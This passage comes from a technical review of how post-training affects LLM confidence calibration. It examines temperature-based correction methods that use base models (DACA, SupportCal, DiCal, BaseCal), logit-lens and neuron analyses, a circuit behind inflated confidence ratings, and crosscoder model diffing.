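so at the best temperature, the tuned logits have the same average whether one weights them by the tuned or the base probabilities. For the swapped model in the table, this happens at a temperature of about 8.5, although its logits are only twice as large as the base model's. If the tuned logits were 0, 2 and 4, so that the base model's favourite came last, the divergence would keep falling as the temperature rose, and no finite value would be best.

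Luo and colleagues state that the best temperature is infinite whenever the base model gives the tuned model's choice less than an equal share of the probability. This holds for two options but not always for more. In the table, Regina's base probability is 0.24, less than a third, yet the best temperature is finite. Luo, Lin and colleagues give the exact condition for a finite best temperature, which is that the average of the tuned logits weighted by the base probabilities must exceed their plain average. For the swapped model, these averages are 2.31 and 2, so the best temperature is finite. For logits of 0, 2 and 4, they are 0.85 and 2, so it is infinite.

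Luo and colleagues propose DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), which fits the temperature only to questions on which the two models choose the same option. They tested it on MedMCQA, MathQA and MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects. The table shows some of their ECE results.

| Tuned model | Questions | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature fitted to labelled answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
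| Qwen3-8B | MMLU | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B | MMLU | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Llama-3-70B | MMLU | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| Llama-3-70B | MedMCQA | 0.198 | 0.035 | 0.036 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | MedMCQA | 0.218 | 0.039 | 0.041 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | MathQA | 0.328 | 0.028 | 0.052 |

DACA does about as well as a temperature fitted to labelled answers, and sometimes better. It also works at each stage of the Tulu 3 recipe. On MedMCQA, it reduced ECE from 0.149 to 0.046 after SFT, from 0.251 to 0.054 after DPO, and from 0.252 to 0.060 after the final reinforcement learning. A single temperature can therefore remove most of the extra miscalibration that DPO added.

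These results are limited as evidence for rescaling because Luo and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each MMLU subject, while rescaling requires the same temperature everywhere.

DACA also works with an unrelated base model, which is the more serious weakness. Using Gemma-3-12B as the reference, it cut GPT-4o's ECE on MedMCQA from 0.212 to 0.070. With Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3-8B, the ECE fell to 0.078 and 0.080. GPT-4o is not a rescaled version of any of these models. A low ECE after DACA means the temperature brought average confidence close to accuracy, which can happen without recovering the base model's probabilities on any single question. The divergence that remains after fitting would test rescaling more directly than ECE does.

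### What to do with the disagreements

DACA discards every question on which the two models disagree, which can be half the data on MathQA. Luo, Lin and colleagues added the discarded questions back a few at a time and found that ECE fell until roughly 40% to 60% of them were included and then rose, so some of these questions evidently help the fit.

Their method, SupportCal, keeps all the disagreements but gives each a weight between 0 and 1. The weight starts as the base model's probability for the tuned model's choice divided by its probability for its own top choice. For the swapped cities this is 0.24 / 0.67, or about 0.37. In a near-tie, with 0.48 against 0.50, it would be 0.96. The ratio can also be high when the base model lacks the relevant knowledge and spreads its probability evenly, so SupportCal multiplies it by the average of the same ratio in other pretrained models of similar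 size. It then fits one temperature to all the questions, giving agreements a weight of 1.

The table gives average ECE. For comparison, it includes a method that averages the tuned model's probabilities over rotated orders of the answer options, without using a base model.

| Questions | Tuned models | Uncorrected | Averaged over option orders | DACA | SupportCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 12 | 0.319 | 0.180 | 0.067 | 0.051 |
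| MathQA | 7 | 0.264 | 0.075 | 0.078 | 0.057 |

SupportCal used two additional pretrained models for the MedMCQA figure and one for MathQA, but the number of models made little difference. It also improved on DACA in classifying the sentiment of tweets, though only from 0.166 to 0.151. Some individual fits were worse than the averages. For Yi-1.5-9B on MathQA, ECE fell from 0.373 to 0.198 with DACA and to 0.113 with SupportCal, so even the better temperature left a considerable error.

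Rotating the options did as well as DACA on MathQA without using any information from the base model, which is another reason not to treat a large drop in ECE as a sign that the base model's confidence has returned. Only comparisons within one set of experiments are reliable, because the uncorrected ECE for Qwen2.5-14B on MathQA is 0.328 in the DACA experiments and 0.245 in the SupportCal ones.

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DiCal*, a later method from DACA's first author, fit a second temperature for disagreements. They treat the two models' choices as a pair of candidates and split the tuned model's chance of being right into two factors:

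- the chance that either candidate is right, which they estimate from the base model's total probability for the pair;
- the chance that the tuned model's candidate is the right one of the two, which they estimate from the support for each in the layers after the models' predictions diverge.

For the swapped cities, the first factor is 0.67 + 0.24 = 0.91. If the later layers split 0.8 to 0.2 in Regina's favour (an invented figure), the target confidence would be 0.91 × 0.8, or about 0.73. On MMLU, DiCal reduced the ECE of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.138 to 0.007.

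They also introduce a version of ECE that exposes errors that cancel out between questions where the tuned and base models agree and questions where they disagree. Suppose the tuned model has a confidence of 0.7 on each of 200 questions. It gets 80 right out of the 100 where the models agree, and 60 right out of the 100 where they disagree. Overall it is right 70% of the time, so its ECE is zero, but its confidence is 0.10 too low when the models agree and 0.10 too high when they disagree. A single temperature can produce this result, and the correction would look perfect under ordinary ECE.

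Needing two temperatures doesn't quite prove that tuning stretched the logits unevenly, because DiCal's second temperature is set to match the tuned model's chance of being right rather than the base model's probabilities. Even a uniformly stretched model could need a different correction on questions where its answer had also changed.

### Scoring the tuned model's answers with the base model

The methods so far need a fixed list of options. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to free-form answers in two ways. In the first, ReEval, the tuned model writes an answer and the base model reads the question and answer. The confidence score is the average probability that the base model gives to the answer's tokens. The second, Proj, avoids running the base model each time. It applies a learned linear map, $Wh + b$, to the tuned model's final-layer vector $h$, which approximates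 the base model's vector for the same text. The base model's unembedding matrix then turns the result into probabilities. Training the map requires questions but no labelled answers.

Tan and colleagues tested the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Olmo 2 7B on MMLU and four sets of factual questions. The table shows their ECE figures, averaged over the three models.

| Questions | Uncorrected | Proj | ReEval |
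|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.242 | 0.070 | 0.057 |
| Natural Questions | 0.483 | 0.286 | 0.264 |
| WebQuestions | 0.399 | 0.195 | 0.181 |
| SQuAD | 0.524 | 0.320 | 0.277 |
| MMLU | 0.204 | 0.058 | 0.041 |

DACA averaged 0.058 on MMLU in the same experiments. The base model was an excellent guide on TriviaQA and MMLU but a poor one on Natural Questions and SQuAD, where fitting a temperature to labelled answers gave about 0.08. Part of the remaining error may come from averaging over tokens, which inflates confidence in longer names.

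One of their experiments bears on whether a single temperature could work for all questions. For Llama 3.1 8B, they fitted a temperature to labelled answers from one dataset and applied it to another, which raised ECE by 0.089 on average compared with fitting and testing on the same dataset. The temperature should transfer if tuning multiplied every logit by the same constant and the base model were well calibrated on every dataset. The table shows that the base model is not, so the required temperature could vary between datasets even if the constant did not. Fitting the temperature to the base model's probabilities instead of the labels, then applying it to a new dataset, would show whether the constant varies.

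The linear map transferred with no loss. It also reduced ECE on TriviaQA after every training stage of Olmo 2, from 0.163 to 0.058 after SFT, from 0.196 to 0.027 after DPO, and from 0.212 to 0.031 in the final model. Tan and colleagues conclude that tuning does not entirely destroy calibration information, since a linear map can recover it from the tuned model's internal states.

That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't favour rescaling over the other explanations. A temperature is one number, while the map for Llama 3.1 8B has about 16.8 million, all trained to reproduce the base model's states. If tuning had created a new component that added a signal for certainty along one direction of the final vector, a linear map could learn to erase that direction, and the base model's calibration would return just as it would after rescaling.

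### Reasoning models

The base model is a much worse guide to models that write out their reasoning before answering. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, scored the answers of five Qwen3 reasoning models (0.6 to 14 billion parameters) with the matching base models, once with the reasoning included and once without it. They compared these scores with *self-consistency*, the share of 100 further samples that reached the same answer. The table shows averages over the five models. The calibration error here squares the gaps before averaging, so it is not comparable with the ECE figures above.

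| Questions | Error: base, answer only | Error: base, with reasoning | Error: self-consistency | AUROC: base, with reasoning | AUROC: self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 0.807 | 0.401 | 0.037 | 0.385 | 0.795 |
| PolyMath (multilingual mathematics) | 0.675 | 0.362 | 0.064 | 0.353 | 0.903 |
| SciQ (science) | 0.608 | 0.245 | 0.168 | 0.418 | 0.817 |
| TriviaQA | 0.479 | 0.245 | 0.123 | 0.357 | 0.894 |
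| WebQuestions | 0.346 | 0.136 | 0.204 | 0.429 | 0.718 |

Zollo and colleagues write that base-derived confidence did worse on every dataset. Their figures show one exception, WebQuestions, where the base model's score for the full response had the lower calibration error. With the reasoning included, though, the base model's AUROC was below 0.5 on all five datasets, including WebQuestions, so wrong answers tended to get higher scores than right ones. One possible cause is that rambling, repetitive reasoning is easy to predict token by token.

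On GSM8K, the error is underconfidence, the opposite of what the other methods correct. The reasoning models got about 91% of these problems right, so an error of 0.807 is only possible if the base models gave these mostly correct answers very low probabilities. This makes sense for a base model that is given the result of a calculation without the steps. The two sets of findings are therefore compatible, because a base model can be a good reference for answers that the tuned model recalls but a bad one for answers that it works out. This also limits how far BaseCal's success on short factual questions can be generalized.

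### Comparing logit margins question by question

A more direct test of rescaling leaves accuracy out altogether. For each question, one chooses two candidate answers in advance, such as the right answer and a common wrong one, and gives both checkpoints exactly the same prompt. Subtracting the wrong answer's logit from the right answer's gives one margin for each model. One then plots the tuned margin against the base margin, with one point per question, and fits a line:

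$$m_{\text{tuned}} = a + s\, m_{\text{base}} + \text{residual}$$

Under exact rescaling, every point lies on a line through the origin, and the slope $s$ is the temperature that would undo the change. The invented numbers below show how other changes would look.

| Question about | Base margin | Rescaled by 3 | Shifted by 2 | Rescaled by 3 for famous places only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous city | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
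| A famous city | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| An obscure village | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| An obscure village | 2.0 | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The second question alone cannot separate the three cases, since all of them give a margin of 3. Averages don't help much either, because a slope of 1.6 or an offset of 0.77 would equally explain the rise in the average first-token margin that Huang and colleagues measured across the Tulu 3 checkpoints. Separating the cases requires questions with a range of base margins, preferably including some where the base model gives the wrong answer a higher probability, because a shift can turn a negative margin positive, as in the first row, but rescaling cannot.

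The meaning of an offset depends on how the margin is defined. If the margin is the right answer minus a wrong one, a positive offset means that the tuned model favours right answers more across all questions, as it might after learning new facts. If it is option A minus option B, the offset is a preference for a letter. Using the base model's top answer minus its runner-up measures confidence directly but biases the result. Some top answers lead only because of a quirk of the prompt, and their leads will tend to shrink in any second model, which makes the slope look too small. Choosing the pair of answers in advance avoids this bias, and averaging over several wordings of each question reduces the noise.

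In the last column, a single line fits badly because the famous cities lie on one line and the obscure villages on another. Such structured residuals would rule out a common temperature as the whole explanation. They could come from selective amplification, rerouting, a new mechanism or a change in what the model knows, and the plot alone isn't enough to tell which.

Even a perfect straight line would describe only the outputs. Two tuned networks could both double the base model's logits on every test question, turning 2, 1 and 0 into 4, 2 and 0. In one, training doubled the scale of the final vector just before the unembedding matrix. In the other, training built a component in a late layer that reads the current ranking of candidates and adds a second copy of it. A temperature of 2 restores the base model's logits in both, and their margin plots are identical, although the second network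 contains a mechanism that the base model and the first network lack. Switching off that component would return the second network to the base model's confidence.

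## Which layers, neurons and circuits carry the change in confidence?

Researchers have found neurons, layers and circuits that affect a language model's confidence, but know much less about which of these training changed. Studies that compared the confidence of base and tuned models looked at weights or at rough layer-by-layer predictions, while those that intervened on confidence inside the network used only tuned models.

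### Neurons that act as a temperature

A feedforward block contains thousands of neurons. Each computes a single number, its activation, from the incoming vector, multiplies a fixed list of output weights by that number, and adds the result to the residual stream. Most neurons in the last layer make some tokens more likely and others less likely. *Entropy neurons* have large output weights but almost no direct effect on which token is most likely, because those weights point in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to nearly zero.

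They affect confidence by lengthening the final vector, which makes normalization shrink all the logits together. If the vector would be $h$ without the neuron, and the neuron adds a vector $n$ at right angles to it, every logit shrinks by a factor of

$$\tau = \sqrt{1 + \frac{\|n\|^2}{\|h\|^2}}$$

This is a temperature $\tau$, which is about 1.41 if $n$ is as long as $h$. With two candidates and a logit margin of 3, the more likely one would then have a probability of 0.95 without the neuron and 0.89 with it. Kumaran and colleagues, summarizing earlier work, describe these neurons as a hedge that limits the model's loss when its prediction is wrong.

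Entropy neurons could therefore explain rescaling, because a tuned model that activated them less would be more confident in the same answers. Du and colleagues looked for a change in these neurons in the last feedforward block of three model families. They compared each neuron's output weights $w$ with the unembedding vector $u_v$ of every token $v$ and calculated how much the match varied across the vocabulary:

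$$\text{LogitVar}(w) = \text{Var}_v\left(\frac{u_v \cdot w}{\|u_v\|\,\|w\|}\right)$$

Du and colleagues looked for entropy neurons by taking the quarter of neurons with the largest weights and selecting the ten with the lowest variance. A neuron with low variance raises or lowers the scores of all tokens by similar amounts. All ten neurons were the same in Llama-3.1-8B and its SFT version, and eight or nine were the same in each of the four other pairs of base and tuned models. In the shared neurons, a ratio combining weight size and variance changed by at most about 2% of its average value. They conclude that the difference in confidence "cannot be attributed to entropy neurons".

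The comparison supports only the conclusion that tuning hardly changed which neurons are *able* to act as a temperature, which is unsurprising because a tuned model starts from the base model's weights. How much a neuron flattens the probabilities also depends on its activation, which Du and colleagues did not measure. In the example above, confidence would rise from 0.89 to 0.95 if the neuron's activation fell to zero in the tuned model, even if its output weights stayed the same. The temperature would also change if the rest of the final vector grew longer.

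A better test would record these neurons' activations in both checkpoints on the same questions, then run the tuned model with the base model's activations in place of its own. If the tuned model's confidence barely fell, these neurons would not be the cause.

### A truth signal that survives tuning

Du and colleagues' findings on truthfulness are stronger because they include interventions. They calculated a truth direction for each model by subtracting the average activation vector for false statements from the average for true ones. They then used each direction to classify statements from the tuned Llama-3.1-8B and to push its judgments from "TRUE" to "FALSE" or the reverse. An effect of 1 would mean the push moved the average judgment all the way to the opposite answer.

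| Statements about | Accuracy, tuned direction | Accuracy, base direction | Effect, tuned direction | Effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish translations | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Classes of animal | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| General facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

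The base model's direction works about as well as the tuned model's own, and the results for Mistral-7B are similar. Tuning therefore kept a signal that could, in principle, limit confidence. However, the test had the model label simple statements as true or false, so it doesn't show whether the same signal affects the probability of "Saskatoon" when the model answers a question.

Huang and colleagues come closer to that question by training classifiers on Mistral-7B's activations to tell confident right answers from confident wrong ones. At layer 31 of 32, the classifiers reached an AUROC of 0.809 before additional DPO and 0.804 after ten passes. They label the earlier model "base", but it is probably the tuned starting checkpoint, because the real base model makes far too few confident errors for this test. Answer probability reached only 0.661 on a smaller sample from the tuned model,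 so the internal states seem to contain information about errors that the output doesn't reflect.

Some of that information may only be about the type of question. In the breakdown by dataset, 72% of the tuned model's confident errors and 50% of its confident right answers came from PopQA, so a classifier that only recognized PopQA questions would score about 0.61.

### Reading predictions from the middle of the network

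The *logit lens* gives a prediction for every layer by treating the vector at that layer as if it were the final one. For the vector $h^{(l)}$ after layer $l$, it calculates

$$p^{(l)} = \text{softmax}\left(W_U\,\text{Norm}(h^{(l)})\right)$$

where $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix and Norm is the final normalization. No extra training is needed, but the results for early layers are hard to interpret. A middle layer may already hold the answer in a form that only later layers convert into the directions the unembedding matrix uses. A flat distribution at layer 15 doesn't prove that the network has yet to settle on an answer.

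Huang and colleagues applied the logit lens to the first token of confident answers. In Mistral-7B, the margin between the top two tokens stayed at or below 0.3 until layer 26, then rose above 4 within three layers. Entropy also stayed above 2 until layer 26. They also recorded the layer from which the eventual output token remained ranked first.

| Model | Base, wrong answers | Base, right answers | Tuned, wrong answers | Tuned, right answers |
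|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B (32 layers) | 27.94 | 27.19 | 28.36 | 27.26 |
| Qwen3-8B (36 layers) | 32.12 | 31.59 | 35.34 | 35.35 |

They conclude that overconfidence emerges in roughly the last 15% of layers. But for both the base and tuned models, they included only answers with a final confidence of at least 0.95. Such answers need a large final margin, so we should expect the margins in both models to end up in the same place. The base group therefore leaves out the important cases, which are questions on which the tuned model is nearly certain and the base model is not. The base models' groups of wrong answers are also small (97 for Mistral and 50 for Qwen).

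The results therefore show where confident answers form in both kinds of model, but not where training made more answers confident. Finding that would require running the same questions through both checkpoints, regardless of how confident the final answers are, and subtracting one model's margin from the other's at each layer. Even then, the layer where the margins diverge may not be the one that training changed. For example, training could change what information an attention head at layer 10 brings in, and an unchanged block at layer 29 could then turn that information into a wider margin.

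In Qwen3-8B, the final token takes the lead more than three layers later in the tuned model than in the base model, for both right and wrong answers. The difference in prompts could explain this. An answer usually begins without a space after the chat format but may begin with one after the base model's prompt, and the two forms are different tokens. If the middle layers rank one form higher and the last layers switch to the other, the final token will take the lead late even if the network determined the name much earlier.

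For Mistral-7B, an appendix to the same paper reports that the tuned model's entropy is already 2.72 standard deviations below the base model's at layer 16. It also reports that the base model's margins stay modest to the end, whereas the main text reports the same late surge in both models. The two descriptions of the margins can't both be right for the same answers. If the entropy gap is real, the models diverge at least ten layers before the margins grow. However, the appendix's formula for the logit lens leaves out the normalization. Without it, a longer vector produces larger logits and lower entropy even if its direction is the same, so the gap may only reflect longer vectors in the tuned model.

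Huang and colleagues also describe the right answer as "suppressed" when the model makes a confident error. On PopQA, the right answer's first token had a median rank of 42 in the tuned Mistral and 16 in the tuned Qwen. On TriviaQA, which has more familiar answers, the median ranks were 6 and 5. But a low rank doesn't show that anything suppressed the answer, because the model may never have learned the fact. Across confident errors, the right token ranked first in 3.8% of cases in the tuned models and 4.1% in the base models, so there is no sign that tuning suppressed it further.

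### Following the same questions through both models

Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Pre-Trained Model as a Dual-Alignment Calibrator for Post-Trained LLMs*, an earlier version of the DiCal paper, compared Llama-3.1-8B with its tuned version on the same MMLU questions. At each layer, they used the logit lens to get probabilities for the answer options, then measured how far apart the two models were with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

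$$D_{JS} = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)$$

$p$ and $q$ are the two models' probabilities, and $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. With base-2 logarithms, the result ranges from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for probabilities with no overlap.

The divergence was negligible in the early layers. It stayed small in later layers when the models chose the same option, but jumped at an intermediate layer when they chose different ones. Luo and colleagues conclude that tuning inflates confidence without changing the decision process when the models agree, and changes the process itself when they disagree.

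The jump helps show where answers change, although the models had to diverge somewhere to reach different answers. The small divergence on questions where the models agree is weaker evidence, because this measure is much more sensitive to a change of answer than to a change of confidence. For example, doubling logits of 2, 1 and 0 raises the top probability from 0.67 to 0.87, but the divergence is only 0.05. Doubling them and also swapping the top two raises the divergence to 0.31. Confidence could therefore rise substantially while the curve stays low, and the curve might not show the layer where the rise began.

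Luo and colleagues also measured how the predicted option's logit builds up from the layer of the jump onward. They applied a softmax to the logits across those layers, which gives more weight to layers with a higher logit, and calculated the entropy of the weights. Extreme confidence went with unusually low entropy in the tuned Qwen2.5-14B, but not in the base model. They interpret low entropy as a sign that the tuned model settles on an answer early and rigidly keeps to it.

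Their formula implies the opposite. If the logit were 10 in each of five layers, the weights would be equal and the entropy would be at its maximum of 1.61. If the logit climbed from 2 to 20, with most of the rise in the last layer, nearly all the weight would fall on that layer and the entropy would be close to zero. Low entropy therefore points to a sharp late rise in the logit, much like the one Huang and colleagues found. It also partly reflects the higher confidence itself, since scaling up all the logits makes the weights more uneven too.

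### A circuit behind inflated ratings

Studies of verbalized confidence have traced its causes in more detail. Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, studied two tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence from 0 to 99. To follow the rating inside the network, they used the average logit of six high ratings minus the average logit of six low ones:

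$$S = \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \{70,75,80,85,90,99\}} z_c \;-\; \frac{1}{6}\sum_{c \in \{0,10,15,20,25,30\}} z_c$$

where $z_c$ is the logit of the first token of rating $c$ at the point where the model is about to give its rating. The subtraction cancels any constant added to all the logits, but not a general flattening, which would lower the score without favouring low ratings. On PopQA, though, changes in the score did track changes in the stated rating, with a correlation of 0.815 in Qwen and 0.734 in Llama.

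For each wrong answer, Zhao and colleagues made a second version of the conversation in which the right answer replaced the model's own. They searched for the circuit using only the cases where this substitution sharply lowered the score, meaning the model had been more confident in its own mistake than in the right answer. For every connection between components, they multiplied the signal's change between the two versions by the score's average sensitivity to that signal at five points between the versions.

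The most important connections led to a small set of components. In Qwen, these were mainly feedforward blocks in the last third of the network. In Llama, they were two attention heads near the middle and several feedforward blocks from the middle to the last layer. At least eight of Qwen's top ten components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both other sets of questions. Removing the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, reduced the score by 74% to 79%.

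Zhao and colleagues then tried to correct the ratings by changing the top ten components just before the model gave its rating. *Mean ablation* replaced each component's output with its average output after the substitution. *Steering* subtracted a fraction of the average difference between the original and substituted versions. The table shows the ECE of the ratings, using the best steering strength for each row.

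| Model | Questions | Unchanged | Mean ablation | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | PopQA | 0.492 | 0.295 | 0.111 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | Natural Questions | 0.551 | 0.374 | 0.103 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | MMLU | 0.281 | 0.261 | 0.188 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | PopQA | 0.570 | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Natural Questions | 0.507 | 0.245 | 0.088 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MMLU | 0.171 | 0.166 | 0.074 |

These components clearly influence the ratings. The gains in calibration are less impressive than they look, because lowering every rating to match poor accuracy also reduces ECE. The *Brier score*, the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), also penalizes ratings that fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. For Llama on PopQA, raising the steering strength from 0.5 to 0.6 lowered ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but worsened the Brier score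 from 0.146 to 0.161. The stronger steering brought the average rating closer to accuracy but made individual ratings somewhat worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the circuit responds to the truth of an answer. They replaced Qwen's wrong answers with four kinds of substitute. In their example, Qwen had answered "architect" to a question about Henry Feilden's occupation.

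| Substitute | Example | Average change in score | Top-ten components shared with the original circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | politician | −8.50 | 10 |
| Right answer in other words | political leader | −8.24 | 9 |
| Plausible wrong answer | priest | −7.71 | 10 |
| Unrelated phrase | board game | −8.68 | 7 |

Replacing the model's own answer with a wrong one lowered the score about as much as replacing it with the right one. The circuit therefore responds to the loss of the model's own answer and does not detect whether an answer is correct. Other circuits are also involved in the ratings. When Zhao and colleagues repeated the search on cases where the right answer *raised* the score, none of the top ten components were the same.

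### An assessment made before anyone asks for it

Zhao and colleagues intervened just before the rating, but the information used for that rating may come from earlier in the text. Kumaran and colleagues examined this in the tuned Gemma 3 27B, which has 62 layers. Their prompt contained a question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a final colon, after which the model gave its rating. The model attends only to the current position and earlier text, so its state at the line break can't depend on the rating instructions.

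Even so, changing this state shifted the ratings in Kumaran and colleagues' experiments. Adding a direction for high or low confidence at the line break had the strongest effect in layers 21 to 25. At the final colon, the effect peaked later, in layers 30 to 35, as expected if the network forms an assessment at the line break and retrieves it at the colon.

Kumaran and colleagues transplanted the line break's state from one question to another to check that it holds confidence rather than details of the answer. A state from a low-rated answer lowered the rating of a high-rated one by more than a state from another high-rated answer did. A state from a high-rated answer raised the rating of a low-rated one. Inserting an unfamiliar state can't alone explain these differences, since every transplant did that.

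The researchers then cut specific attention links in a shorter prompt. Cutting the link from the final colon to the line break changed the first token of the rating in about 21% of trials. Cutting the colon's links to the question and answer changed it in about 10%, no more than cutting its link to an unimportant token. The model therefore seems to retrieve an existing assessment at the colon instead of making a new one. Other routes also contribute, because restoring only the state at the line break after scrambling the answer recovered about 24% of the lost confidence.

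Kumaran and colleagues argue that models assess their answers automatically as they produce them. Their experiments show that the assessment comes before the request for a rating. But the prompt begins with an introduction to a question and an answer the model gave earlier, which already presents the answer as something to look back on. It is less certain that models make the same assessment in ordinary conversation.

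In Gemma, six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 10% of the variation in ratings, and the state at the line break explained a further 38%. If the smaller models work in the same way, Zhao and colleagues' circuit responds to more than answer probability. A substitute answer is usually one that the model considered less likely than its own, but this would account for only part of the drop.

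Neither study tested a base model. Kumaran and colleagues repeated parts of their work on Qwen 2.5 7B and the reasoning model Magistral Small, but both are also tuned. The studies can therefore show where tuned models form and report a rating, but not whether post-training created those pathways, strengthened them or left them unchanged. Zhao and colleagues suggest that post-training may strengthen a tendency toward high ratings, and they propose comparing pretrained, SFT and RLHF checkpoints to test this.

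Such a comparison could examine the stored assessment and the rating separately. Suppose a base model, after a few solved examples that end in ratings, rates "Saskatoon" 60, and the tuned model rates it 95. One could train a classifier to predict the base model's ratings from its state at the line break, then apply the classifier to the tuned model. If the classifier still predicted about 60, the change would probably lie in how later layers turn the assessment into a number. If it predicted 95, the assessment would have changed. The test works only if the direction for confidence stays in the same place after tuning. Tuning left the direction for truth in place but moved the direction for refusal.

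## What can a crosscoder say about a confidence feature's origin?

A crosscoder can show that a signal in the tuned model is weak or absent in the base model on the same text. It can't show that tuning created the signal, because the base model may use the same signal on other text. Researchers have mostly tried crosscoders on chat behaviour such as refusal, so conclusions about confidence are based largely on how the method works.

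### One dictionary for two models

Du and colleagues needed labelled true and false statements to find their truth direction, but a crosscoder can be trained without labels. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called *latents*, each of which ideally stands for one concept. A network can represent more concepts than its vectors have dimensions as long as few are active at once. The dictionary therefore has more latents than the vectors have dimensions, and training favours describing each vector with few latents.

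Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method at Anthropic. Both models read the same text, and at each token one records the base model's activation vector $h^B$ and the tuned model's vector $h^T$ from the same layer. An encoder combines the pair into one activation for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^B \cdot h^B + e_j^T \cdot h^T + b_j\right)$$

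Here $e_j^B$, $e_j^T$ and $b_j$ are learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Two decoders then reconstruct the two vectors from the same activations:

$$\tilde h^B = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^B + c^B, \qquad \tilde h^T = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^T + c^T$$

where $d_j^B$ and $d_j^T$ are the latent's directions in each model and $c^B$ and $c^T$ are constants. Training minimizes

$$\|h^B - \tilde h^B\|^2 + \|h^T - \tilde h^T\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j\left(\|d_j^B\| + \|d_j^T\|\right)$$

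The first two terms measure reconstruction error. The last is an L1 penalty that adds, for each active latent, its activation multiplied by the combined length of its two decoder vectors.

A latent has one activation per token, shared by both models, so it can't be active in one model and inactive in the other. Its decoder vectors for the two models can still differ in length or direction. If a concept is active only in the tuned model at some tokens, the crosscoder needs a latent whose base decoder vector is close to zero.

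The penalty makes such latents more likely because it adds the two vectors' lengths separately. Suppose the lengths are 0.1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model. Removing the base vector lowers the sum by 0.1. If the penalty instead measured the two as one long vector, removing the base part would reduce the length only from 3.0017 to 3.

To sort the latents, Lindsey and colleagues compare the decoder lengths. One version of their measure is

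$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^T\| - \|d_j^B\|}{\max(\|d_j^T\|, \|d_j^B\|)}\right)$$

A latent's relative decoder norm is 0 if it contributes only to the base model, 0.5 if it contributes equally to both models, and 1 if it contributes only to the tuned model. Lindsey and colleagues trained a dictionary of a million latents on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and found three clear groups. Between four and five thousand latents were specific to each model, and they interpreted these as concepts that the model learned or forgot during fine-tuning. They called the work preliminary and could not readily interpret most of these latents.

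A few thousand of the shared latents pointed in unrelated or even opposite directions in the two models. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that in these cases the tuned model uses an old concept in a new way, so shared latents, as well as those that belong to only one model, could explain a change in behaviour.

### How an amplified signal can look new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that a latent can have no base decoder vector even though its signal is present in the base model. The first of the two causes it identified is *complete shrinkage*, in which the penalty reduces the base decoder vector to zero because the signal is weaker in the base model.

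One dimension is enough to show this. Suppose a confidence signal has a strength of 1 in the base model and 3 in the tuned model, and the penalty has a weight of 2. Reconstructing a signal of strength $a$ as $r$ then costs

$$(a - r)^2 + 2r$$

The loss is lowest at $r = a - 1$, or at zero if $a$ is 1 or less. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs the tuned signal, whose strength is 3, as 2, and the base signal, whose strength is 1, as 0. The relative norm $\Delta$ is then 1, the same as for a signal that the base model lacks, even though training only tripled this signal's strength.

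*Latent Scaling*, Minder and colleagues' test for such errors, skips the base decoder. It takes the latent's contribution to the tuned model, $f_j d_j^T$, and finds the multiple of it that best fits the base model's actual activations over many tokens:

$$\beta_j^B = \arg\min_\beta \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^T - h^B(x_i)\right\|^2 = \frac{\sum_i f_j(x_i)\, d_j^T \cdot h^B(x_i)}{\|d_j^T\|^2 \sum_i f_j(x_i)^2}$$

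Fitting the tuned model's activations in the same way gives $\beta_j^T$. In the example, the latent contributes 2, so the coefficients are 1/2 = 0.5 for the base model and 3/2 = 1.5 for the tuned one. Their ratio, one third, matches the true ratio between the signals. The table compares this case with three others, all using the same penalty.

| Signal | Strength, base → tuned | Reconstruction, base → tuned | Relative norm $\Delta$ | Latent Scaling ratio |
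|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 → 3 | 2 → 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Amplified threefold | 1 → 3 | 0 → 2 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Amplified sixfold | 0.5 → 3 | 0 → 2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| New | 0 → 3 | 0 → 2 | 1 | 0 |

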